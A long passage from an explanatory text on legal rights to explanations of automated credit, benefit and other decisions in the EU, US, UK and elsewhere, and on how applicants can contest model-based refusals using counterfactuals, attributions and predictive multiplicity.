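Reasons are harder to obtain if an official or loan officer genuinely considers the file. The Romanian applicant's benefits office could say that a language model only drafted a recommendation and an official made the decision. If that is true, the decision wasn't solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) probably doesn't help her.

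Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or job applications. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

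Under Article 86, the benefits office would have to disclose that a model recommended refusal, explain what the official did with the recommendation, and name the main grounds, such as incomplete proof of income. The applicant would then have a reason that she can rebut and that somebody has to defend. The article doesn't expressly require the office to explain how the model arrived at its recommendation. If her nationality made the model stricter about her payslips, and the official honestly believed that the payslips were incomplete, the office could satisfy the article without mentioning nationality.

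Article 86 also doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act because it is a medical device, and it doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which the German reform implements, applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. She can also express her view and have the lender review the decision. The lender must tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states have had to apply national rules based on the directive since 20 November 2026. A refused borrower is better off relying on these rules because she doesn't have to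 prove that no human was involved.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Article 113 of the AI Act made most of the regulation applicable from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 then postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. In the European Commission's November 2025 proposal for that change, the postponement covered Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under that wording, the right to an explanation has applied since the original date of 2 August 2026.

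A bank or office can make the serious counterargument that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. If Article 6 doesn't apply until December 2027, there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until then. An applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that telling somebody what part a system played doesn't depend on any of the postponed technical standards. A court could accept either reading, since the applicant's is more consistent with the chapter division and the bank's fits the purpose of the delay.

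Another obstacle is Article 111, which exempts many high-risk systems put into use before the new rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant loses nothing by citing Article 86 in her letter, but she shouldn't let her case depend on it before December 2027.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would list the circumstances in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would settle an old dispute in favour of lenders, who might otherwise struggle to show that automation is necessary, because their employees can assess loans too.

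Another part of the proposal would let organisations reject access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies could try to use this against a refused applicant who asks for her data to prepare a lawsuit. The proposal doesn't remove Article 15(1)(h), and the existing wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a new one.

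### What a deep network's owner could send

None of these rulings concerned a deep network. The Federal Court of Justice described a statistical procedure that compares a person with groups of earlier customers, and SCHUFA already rated each type of data separately. How far the same duties can be fulfilled for a deep network depends on what the bank sends:

| Sent to the applicant | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
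|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | A complete description | Nearly everything, for a reader who can't run them |
| Gradient | The effect of very small changes | Facts that matter only over larger changes |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | Each fact's share in the difference from a stated reference point | The result for other values, or for another comparison |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have led to approval | How the network used the other facts |
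| Anchor | Facts that were almost always enough for a refusal | What would have led to approval |
| Reasons written by a language model | Claims she can compare with her file | Whether those reasons affected the output |
| Readable model with her figures | The whole calculation | Why the weights are what they are |

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to defend in court because they match the suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and an expert can confirm each one by running the network. However, the company must explain how it used the applicant's data, and a counterfactual about debt doesn't show how the network used her income.

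An attribution covers all the facts at once and looks more like the account of weights that the Federal Court of Justice demands. But the main reason it gives can change with the reference point, which the bank normally chooses. An attribution that doesn't name its reference point is therefore unlikely to satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Even one that names it may not describe a "principle" in the sense of that ruling. A principle should also hold for similar applicants, and the theorems discussed earlier show that these attributions can't guarantee that.

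The duty to explain how types of data are weighed against each other raises a deeper problem, because a network needn't weigh them the same way for everyone. At the loan applicant's own values, an extra thousand euros of debt lowers her score by twice as many points as losing a thousand euros of income. A man with the same income, a debt of 1 and 3 years at his address would lose no points from an extra thousand euros of debt. The bank could report an average weight for all customers, but this might be wrong for both of them. It could report the applicant's own local weights, but these may change as soon as she repays some of her debt. The bank can use the formula to describe this interaction in one sentence, but a network with thirty inputs may contain far too many interactions to describe in a letter.

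The most defensible answer from a bank with a deep network would therefore list the data actually used and the cutoff, and describe any human involvement. It would also include several counterfactuals that the bank has checked on the network, and an attribution whose method and reference group the bank had fixed before anyone complained. A court might accept this as a sufficient account of how the bank used her data. It might also find that a bank that can't describe how its network weighs debt against income has not explained the "principles actually applied".

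The bank can't easily justify withholding its reasons by saying that nobody understands the network. In their 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities wrote that complexity is no excuse for failing to inform people. A lender that could have used an equally accurate points card would find it especially hard to justify making its customers bear the consequences of its choice of a network.

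## Obtaining the reasons in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

An American lender that refuses a loan must give specific reasons, whether an employee or a network made the decision. The applicant doesn't have to prove that no human was involved, as she may have to in Europe. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B, a federal rule, contains the details. For decisions outside credit, Americans mostly have to rely on the Constitution if a public body made the decision, or on newer state laws if a company did.

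### What a refusal notice must contain

A lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has the information it normally considers. It can include its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under Regulation B, failing to reach the passing score is not a sufficient reason, so a letter containing only the loan applicant's score of −1 would be unlawful.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on these duties. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If she fails an automated scoring stage, the reasons must come from that stage.

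However, a lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The bank could therefore send the loan applicant just three phrases, for income, debt and length of residence. She would then know which entries in her file to check. That may be all she needs if the bank has recorded a debt she has already paid off. If the entries are correct, she still wouldn't know the cutoff, how far she was from it, or that the network compares her debt with her years at the address.

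The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that use a credit bureau's report to disclose that they used it and, if they relied on a credit score, to give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the bureau's score, so they can't replace the lender's own reasons. Employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports also have to notify people they turn down.

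### How lenders select the reasons

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason. The official commentary gives two acceptable methods, both of which assume that each factor has its own score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

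The two methods can give different answers. On the points card described earlier, the loan applicant gets 2 points for income, −3 for debt and 1 for years at her address. Suppose people who only just pass get 2, −3 and 2 on average. She falls short of them only on years at her address. If the average for all applicants is 3, −1 and 2, she falls furthest short of that average on debt. The bank may use either method.

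The loan network doesn't score debt separately, so a lender with such a model can use an attribution instead. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed the Wells Fargo procedure mentioned earlier, which selects reasons by their Shapley values. They report that lenders commonly choose a reference profile with the best or nearly the best value for every factor, and suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Compared with an ideal customer who has a high income, no debt and twenty years at the same address, the loan applicant loses two points for debt, two for length of residence and one for income.

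Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her. They also show how dividing a joint effect can hide a mistake. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the 4 units equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries, although correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 units. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it after reading the notice.

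It is uncertain how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for real lenders' refusals, but a simulation suggests that it could be common. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model made of many decision trees on artificial credit files. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had only just passed, then with 50 chosen from that group for their similarity to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same main reason for 93 per cent.

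In an extreme case that Sudjianto and Burakov selected, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Late payment was the main reason when the applicant was compared with people chosen at random, who used just as much of their credit on average. Credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with similar people, who had all paid late too but used only 27 per cent of their credit.

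The commentary also allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two example methods. An applicant could argue that a method is too different if it changes the main reason given to a third of the people refused. The lender could reply that the two example methods may give different main reasons just as often. Regulation B doesn't settle this, and it doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

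### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model was no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders had to be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

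Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could not just tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it didn't match the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused somebody because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

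Some lenders fell well short of these standards. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables, and who had not validated that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test the method, and the lenders submitted reports on their efforts. FinRegLab, a research organisation that tested explanation tools for adverse action notices in 2022 and 2023, was cautiously optimistic that the tools could help lenders manage these models, but a lender still has to show that its tool works on its own model.

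The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau withdrew the documents because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general, and it didn't dispute their content. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as not necessarily final, but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

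Even without the circulars, the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific reasons that describe the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular therefore remains a strong argument. The footnote on validation is easier to dispute, because the commentary requires accuracy but doesn't prescribe how a lender must prove it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

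Another change limits what an applicant can do with the reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a factor that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The applicant might learn that length of residence counted against her and suspect that this factor mostly excludes immigrants, but Regulation B now supports her complaint only if she can show intentional discrimination. NCLC reports that a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the rule.

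### Two courts on secret scores

When a public body takes away somebody's liberty or property, the US Constitution requires due process, which normally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them. A job can count as property if the employee has a legal claim to keep it. In two well-known cases, courts applied this principle to a secret calculation very differently.

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to their pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert got limited access but couldn't reproduce the scores. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for all teachers, which could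 have changed other teachers' scores.

In May 2017, a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this procedure was unfair, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. The court accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but said this didn't entitle the district to base dismissals on them. It rejected the separate argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for decisions. The case was settled later that year, before a final judgment on the procedure. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them.

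In *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk program discussed earlier, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program weighed his answers.

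The court held in 2016 that he could check the information the score was based on, because it came from his own answers and public records. The judge also had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the company keeps the weights secret, that the score is based on groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies suggest the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

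The cases differ largely in the score's role. The Houston teachers had evidence that a score alone could end their employment, while the Wisconsin court treated Loomis's score as one consideration among several. The Wisconsin court was also satisfied that Loomis could verify the inputs to the calculation, whereas the Houston court asked whether teachers could verify the result. In the loan example, the Wisconsin standard would let the applicant correct an error in her recorded debt, but only the Houston standard would let her discover that the bank had miscalculated her score.

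The Houston standard seems better suited to a decision that rests on a score. The warnings required in Wisconsin may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help the judge work out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome in *Loomis*, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Neither decision binds courts nationwide, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

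In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Pickett* that a murder defendant's experts could examine the source code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence, subject to an order protecting the company's secrets. In 2022, the Supreme Court of Michigan allowed people whom a computer system had wrongly accused of unemployment benefit fraud to seek damages from the state. The state had taken money from their wages and tax refunds without giving them a fair chance to respond. Customers of a private bank can't make these constitutional arguments, because due process binds only the state.

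### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for companies that use automated technology to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Companies already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employee's involvement exempts a decision only if the employee can interpret the technology's output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

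A company must explain in advance how the technology works and what the company uses it for. Afterwards, a person can ask what logic produced the output about them and how the company used that output in the decision. The company may withhold trade secrets. It must normally let people opt out of the automated process, but in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

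These rules may do little for the loan applicant, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. She still has her federal right to specific reasons. The Californian rules are more likely to help someone rejected by an employer's software.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how far an AI system had contributed, and which data the system had used. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

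The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about loans, jobs, housing and insurance, so a company can't avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the decision. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The affected person can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a human review, but the company must provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable, which gives it room to refuse. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The start date has already moved twice, so an adviser should check the current text before relying on it.

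### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the EU's data protection rules after Brexit but has loosened those on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without the person's consent, a contract or specific legal permission. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

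In return, the company must give the person information about the decision and let her state her view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and was made without meaningful human involvement. The government can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation. The loan applicant can still request her data and meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

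It is less clear in the United Kingdom than in the European Union how much detail the applicant would get. British courts may take account of the recent EU judgments on credit scores, but they don't have to follow them. A British credit bureau could therefore argue again that only the bank made a decision. A lender that refuses a consumer loan on the basis of a bureau's information must name the bureau, so the applicant can at least find out which one to ask.

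The most detailed official advice is the guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data the organisation used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and the system's effects. This list is useful because it includes matters that no attribution can show, such as whom to ask for a review. The guidance isn't legally binding and predates the new articles. The regulator consulted on draft guidance about those articles in 2026.

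Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also been required to have a procedure for data protection complaints and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. An applicant can use the procedure to demand missing information, but the 30-day deadline doesn't apply to the answer, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the loan decision.

### Rights in other countries

Several other countries give people an explicit right to an explanation or a review:

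| Place | Who can ask | What they can ask for | Whom they can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision | An explanation or review, and in some serious cases the right to refuse the decision | Companies and public bodies, except for certain automated administrative acts |
| China | Anyone whose rights an automated decision greatly affects | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means | The organisation that handles the data |
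| Brazil | Anyone whose interests a fully automated decision affects | A review, and information about the criteria and procedures | The company or public body responsible for the data |
| Quebec, Canada | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision | The data used, the reasons and the main factors, and a chance to address an employee who can review the decision | The business or public body that made the decision |

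In Brazil, the right to review doesn't guarantee review by a person. The president vetoed that requirement in 2019, so a company may be able to run the case through a computer again. If the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. Quebec's law requires more, since the organisation must give the reasons for the particular decision and the principal factors and parameters behind it. An attribution could help provide these, but the law doesn't prescribe which comparison it should use.

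South Korea also has a separate law on credit information, which lets people ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and the data behind it. They can submit favourable information, have mistakes corrected and request a new calculation. If the loan applicant's file overstates her debt, a new calculation could get her the loan without anyone having to explain the network.

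## Gathering evidence that a decision is wrong

Once the loan applicant has a copy of her file and some account of how the bank used it, she can start to argue that the refusal was a mistake. The bank may have had wrong facts about her, trained a network that makes inaccurate predictions about people like her, or failed to ask about something that would have changed its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set out what she would have to show in each case. They judge the decision by the bank's own aims and the level of risk it accepts, so she doesn't need to persuade the bank that its lending policy is unjust.

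### Three decisions about one applicant

In symbols, their framework compares the bank's actual decision with the normatively and epistemically correct ones described earlier:

normatively correct decision: lend if y = 1

epistemically correct decision: lend if p(x) > τ

actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, x is her true data, p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with those data, p̂ is the model's estimate of that chance, x̃ is the data on file, and τ is the bank's cutoff. Freiesleben and colleagues rank four claims that she could make, from the strongest ground for a reversal to the weakest:

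| Her claim | Their name for it | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Normative contestability | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Her true data entitled her to the loan at the bank's own cutoff | Epistemic contestability | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The bank decides wrongly about somebody similar to her | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
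| The model misjudges the chances of somebody similar to her | Somewhere inaccuracy | A LIME weight that points the wrong way |

The standard explanation methods support only the two weakest claims. Nearly every model is wrong about some people, so neither claim gives the bank a reason to reverse this particular refusal.

### What an absurd explanation proves

Many researchers expected more from explanations. In their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described how an explanation can support a challenge to a decision. People learn from it what the model does and judge by intuition whether that makes sense.

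Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, trained a decision tree on German credit files. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have accepted a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Asking for more money shouldn't make a borrower safer, so something is wrong with this tree. It was right about only 68 per cent of the test cases, while calling everyone a good risk would have been right about 70 per cent.

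If two requests that differ by 38 deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may have been accepting the larger request, so this doesn't show that the person should have got the loan.

A small model that Freiesleben and colleagues constructed makes this precise. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend if the chance is at least 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. Each kind of explanation can then expose a real error without showing that the decision it explains was wrong:

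- **Counterfactual.** Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, which is correct. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, enough for a loan. Two such similar people should be treated alike, and the model's error is to accept the one at 0.26.
- **LIME.** Someone at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8. LIME reports a weight of −2, as if a higher x made repayment less likely, so the model is inaccurate here. Yet it accepts everyone within 0.1 of this person, and all of them should get a loan.
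- **Anchor.** The model accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a perfect anchor for someone at 0.55. This conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan. The conflict concerns people between 0.25 and 0.5, and the person at 0.55 was rightly accepted.

The third example works only because the sound rule doesn't cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover somebody's case and required a loan, a refusal would be wrong, but the rule and the refusal would be enough to prove this without the anchor.

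Intuitions can also be mistaken. Any bank with a cutoff treats some nearly identical people differently, even if it knows everyone's true chance of repaying. The loan network's decision to accept the applicant with a debt of 2,500 euros but refuse her with a debt of 2,510 can therefore look arbitrary without being wrong. Selbst and Barocas themselves warned against relying on intuition, because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. They recommended asking how and why the developers built the model as they did.

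### Enough for a review

Explanations are more useful when the standard of proof is lower. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and requires only the former. The person with the strange German refusal would easily meet this standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

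A counterfactual can be most useful as evidence of discrimination. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, race affected his own result. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside such ethical grounds for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. Applicants may also have to test combinations of characteristics, because a model that rejects a Black woman could also reject a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man. Three forbidden characteristics, each with one alternative value, give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

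Their second case is about a pattern that doesn't fit the person. A model predicts that a man, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may still be right even if he refutes the model's reason for it.

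Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. A woman whose bank has overstated her debt-to-income ratio will notice the error only if her counterfactual mentions that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records instead.

### Wrong data

If the loan applicant has already repaid 1,000 euros of the debt on file, her true score is 1 instead of −1, and she can prove it with just the receipt and one run of the network. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an error makes a decision epistemically wrong if the model is correct. That is a large assumption, but a bank can hardly dispute it without admitting that it shouldn't have relied on the model.

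An error matters only if correcting it changes the decision, but several small errors may change it when corrected together. Suppose her income is really 2,500 euros and her debt is 2,750. Correcting either figure alone raises her score from −1 to −0.5, still below the cutoff. Correcting both raises it to 0. She should therefore check the whole file and ask for one recalculation that includes every correction.

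Freiesleben and colleagues list typical errors, such as outdated employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records about someone else with the same name. They propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice. A person could then find out whether an error affects the result before paying for a certificate to prove it.

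### Equally good models that disagree

If the file is correct, she can question the network. Suppose the bank could just as well have trained this one:

score = 4 − 2 × max(0, 3 − income) − max(0, debt − years at address)

The second network penalises low income twice as heavily as the bank's network and debt half as heavily. The applicant's score is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so she would get the loan. Somebody with an income of 500 euros and no debt would now be refused, because their score would fall from 1.5 to −1. The two networks can still be equally accurate overall. If they give different results for 60 of 1,000 test cases and each is correct in 30 of those, they make the same number of mistakes. Researchers call such differences between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

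Now suppose the bank trains ten networks that are equally good, and four of them approve her. Nobody knows which decision is epistemically correct, but there are only two possibilities. If she should get the loan, the six networks that refuse her are wrong. If she shouldn't, the four that approve her are wrong. At least four in ten are therefore wrong about her in either case, which gives the lower bound of Freiesleben and colleagues:

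chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

This is the chance that the bank's training procedure, which involves arbitrary choices such as random starting weights, produces a network that decides her case wrongly. It is not the chance that she would repay, and it describes the procedure before anyone knows which network will result. Once the bank has a network that refuses her, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of either. She therefore can't conclude that there is a 40 per cent chance that this refusal is wrong. She can say that the bank's procedure was unreliable for her file and ask why the bank prefers the network it happened to train, a question it may have no good answer to. This is weaker evidence than a receipt for a repaid debt.

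Ten networks are also too few for a precise figure. If four of ten approve her, the share approving her among all such networks could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Samples this small tend to underestimate the share of networks that disagree with the majority. If all such networks were split evenly, samples of ten would put that share at 38 per cent on average instead of 50.

Both sides could manipulate the count. The applicant's expert could keep training networks until one approves her, and the bank could train ten near-copies of its own network. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the networks to be drawn at random from the plausible, accurate ones, without regard to the person's data. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same formula under the name "conflict ratio" in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*,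 and show why the training data should vary too. In one experiment, they mixed the two outcomes evenly for half of the cases, so that no model could predict them. Models trained on identical data still agreed on many of these cases, which hid the conflict. Training just 200 models on random resamples of the data revealed most of it.

Their threshold for "comparable" models is generous, however. In their experiments on artificial data and on American employment data, they counted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. A bank could fairly object that such a model is worse than its own.

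### How often this happens

The share of people whose predictions change between similarly accurate models varies widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studied predictions of rearrest in the American COMPAS data. Among models within 1 per cent of the best one's error, switching to a single other model could change 17 per cent of predictions. For 44 per cent of people, at least one of the models disagreed with the best. The share can also differ between ethnic groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) found that the estimated risk of rearrest changed substantially between competing models for 39 per cent of African Americans, 49 per cent of white people and 98 per cent of Hispanic people.

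Deep networks show the same problem. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained each of several networks 50 times on medical images, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images that got conflicting predictions was only 1.2 per cent for one blood-cell network. It was 50 per cent for one breast-ultrasound network, which had just 546 training images, so the diagnosis for half of those patients could depend on the random starting weights.

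Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that gaining accuracy through more complex models should increase such conflicts. But Lockfisch and colleagues found that, among networks that were already large, when a bigger network was more accurate, its runs also agreed more often. Otherwise, size made little difference.

Agreement among networks doesn't prove that a prediction is right. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that their networks consistently misclassified. If all ten of the bank's networks output a refusal for the loan applicant, they may share a mistake, since they were trained on data from the same past borrowers and use the same three facts. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the developers didn't try enough different models.

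The most reassuring results come from Catalonia, where prisons have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate points cards and tested them on 1,881 releases. Two cards chosen at random gave the same prediction in 91 per cent of cases, and nearly 70 per cent of people got the same prediction from all 78. For the rest, the prediction depended on the choice of card, even though anybody could read every card. The cards weighted the facts differently, which shows that models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements for the cards may have helped to make the predictions consistent. One requirement was that progress in rehabilitation must never raise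 a person's risk score.

### Disagreement near the cutoff

Most of the disagreement in Catalonia concerned people close to the threshold, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also notes that predictions vary most there. A split vote may therefore only show that the applicant is a borderline case. Suppose the bank lends to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Ten networks might put the applicant's chance between 78 and 82 per cent, or between 40 and 95 per cent, and split four to six in both cases. In the first case the estimates nearly agree, and she is a borderline applicant. In the second they differ so much that they reveal very little about her chance of repaying. She should therefore ask for the ten estimates as well as the vote.

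A borderline result may still be a reason to lend. A cutoff of 80 per cent makes sense if a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, for example 400 euros against 100. At a 79 per cent chance of repayment, the bank would lose 0.21 × 400 − 0.79 × 100 = 5 euros on average. If it can't tell whether her true chance is 79 or 81 per cent, lending to her costs it very little on average.

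Singh and Castillo propose such a rule for prisons, under which each inmate gets the lowest risk score from any of the 78 cards. They describe it as a built-in appeal, because inmates don't have to find the favourable card themselves. The share of people wrongly rated as likely to reoffend was 28 per cent under this rule, compared with 43 per cent for single cards built without the search for equal error rates. But the rule missed 31 per cent of actual reoffenders instead of 17 per cent. Each added card also makes the rule more lenient, so an institution would have to fix the number of cards in advance.

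### Is there a true chance to be wrong about?

The bank could object that its network can't be wrong about the applicant's chance of repaying, because there is no fact about that chance. She will either repay or default, and this happens only once. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can observe an individual probability. They imagine one world in which every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain, and another in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0 or 100 per cent. Nobody could use weather records to tell which world they were in. Similarly, if 60 of 100 applicants with identical data repay, each may have had a 60 per cent chance, or 60 may have been certain to repay and 40 certain to default.

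Freiesleben and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty, because their p(x) is the repayment rate among people with the same data. If a bank records three rounded facts about each customer, it may have enough customers with the same data to measure that rate. If it records thirty, the applicant may be the only person with her data, and the bank has to decide which less similar people to count. Her chance of repaying may look high among people with her income and low among people with her debt. The epistemically correct decision is still well defined in this case, but nobody can measure the repayment rate it depends on.

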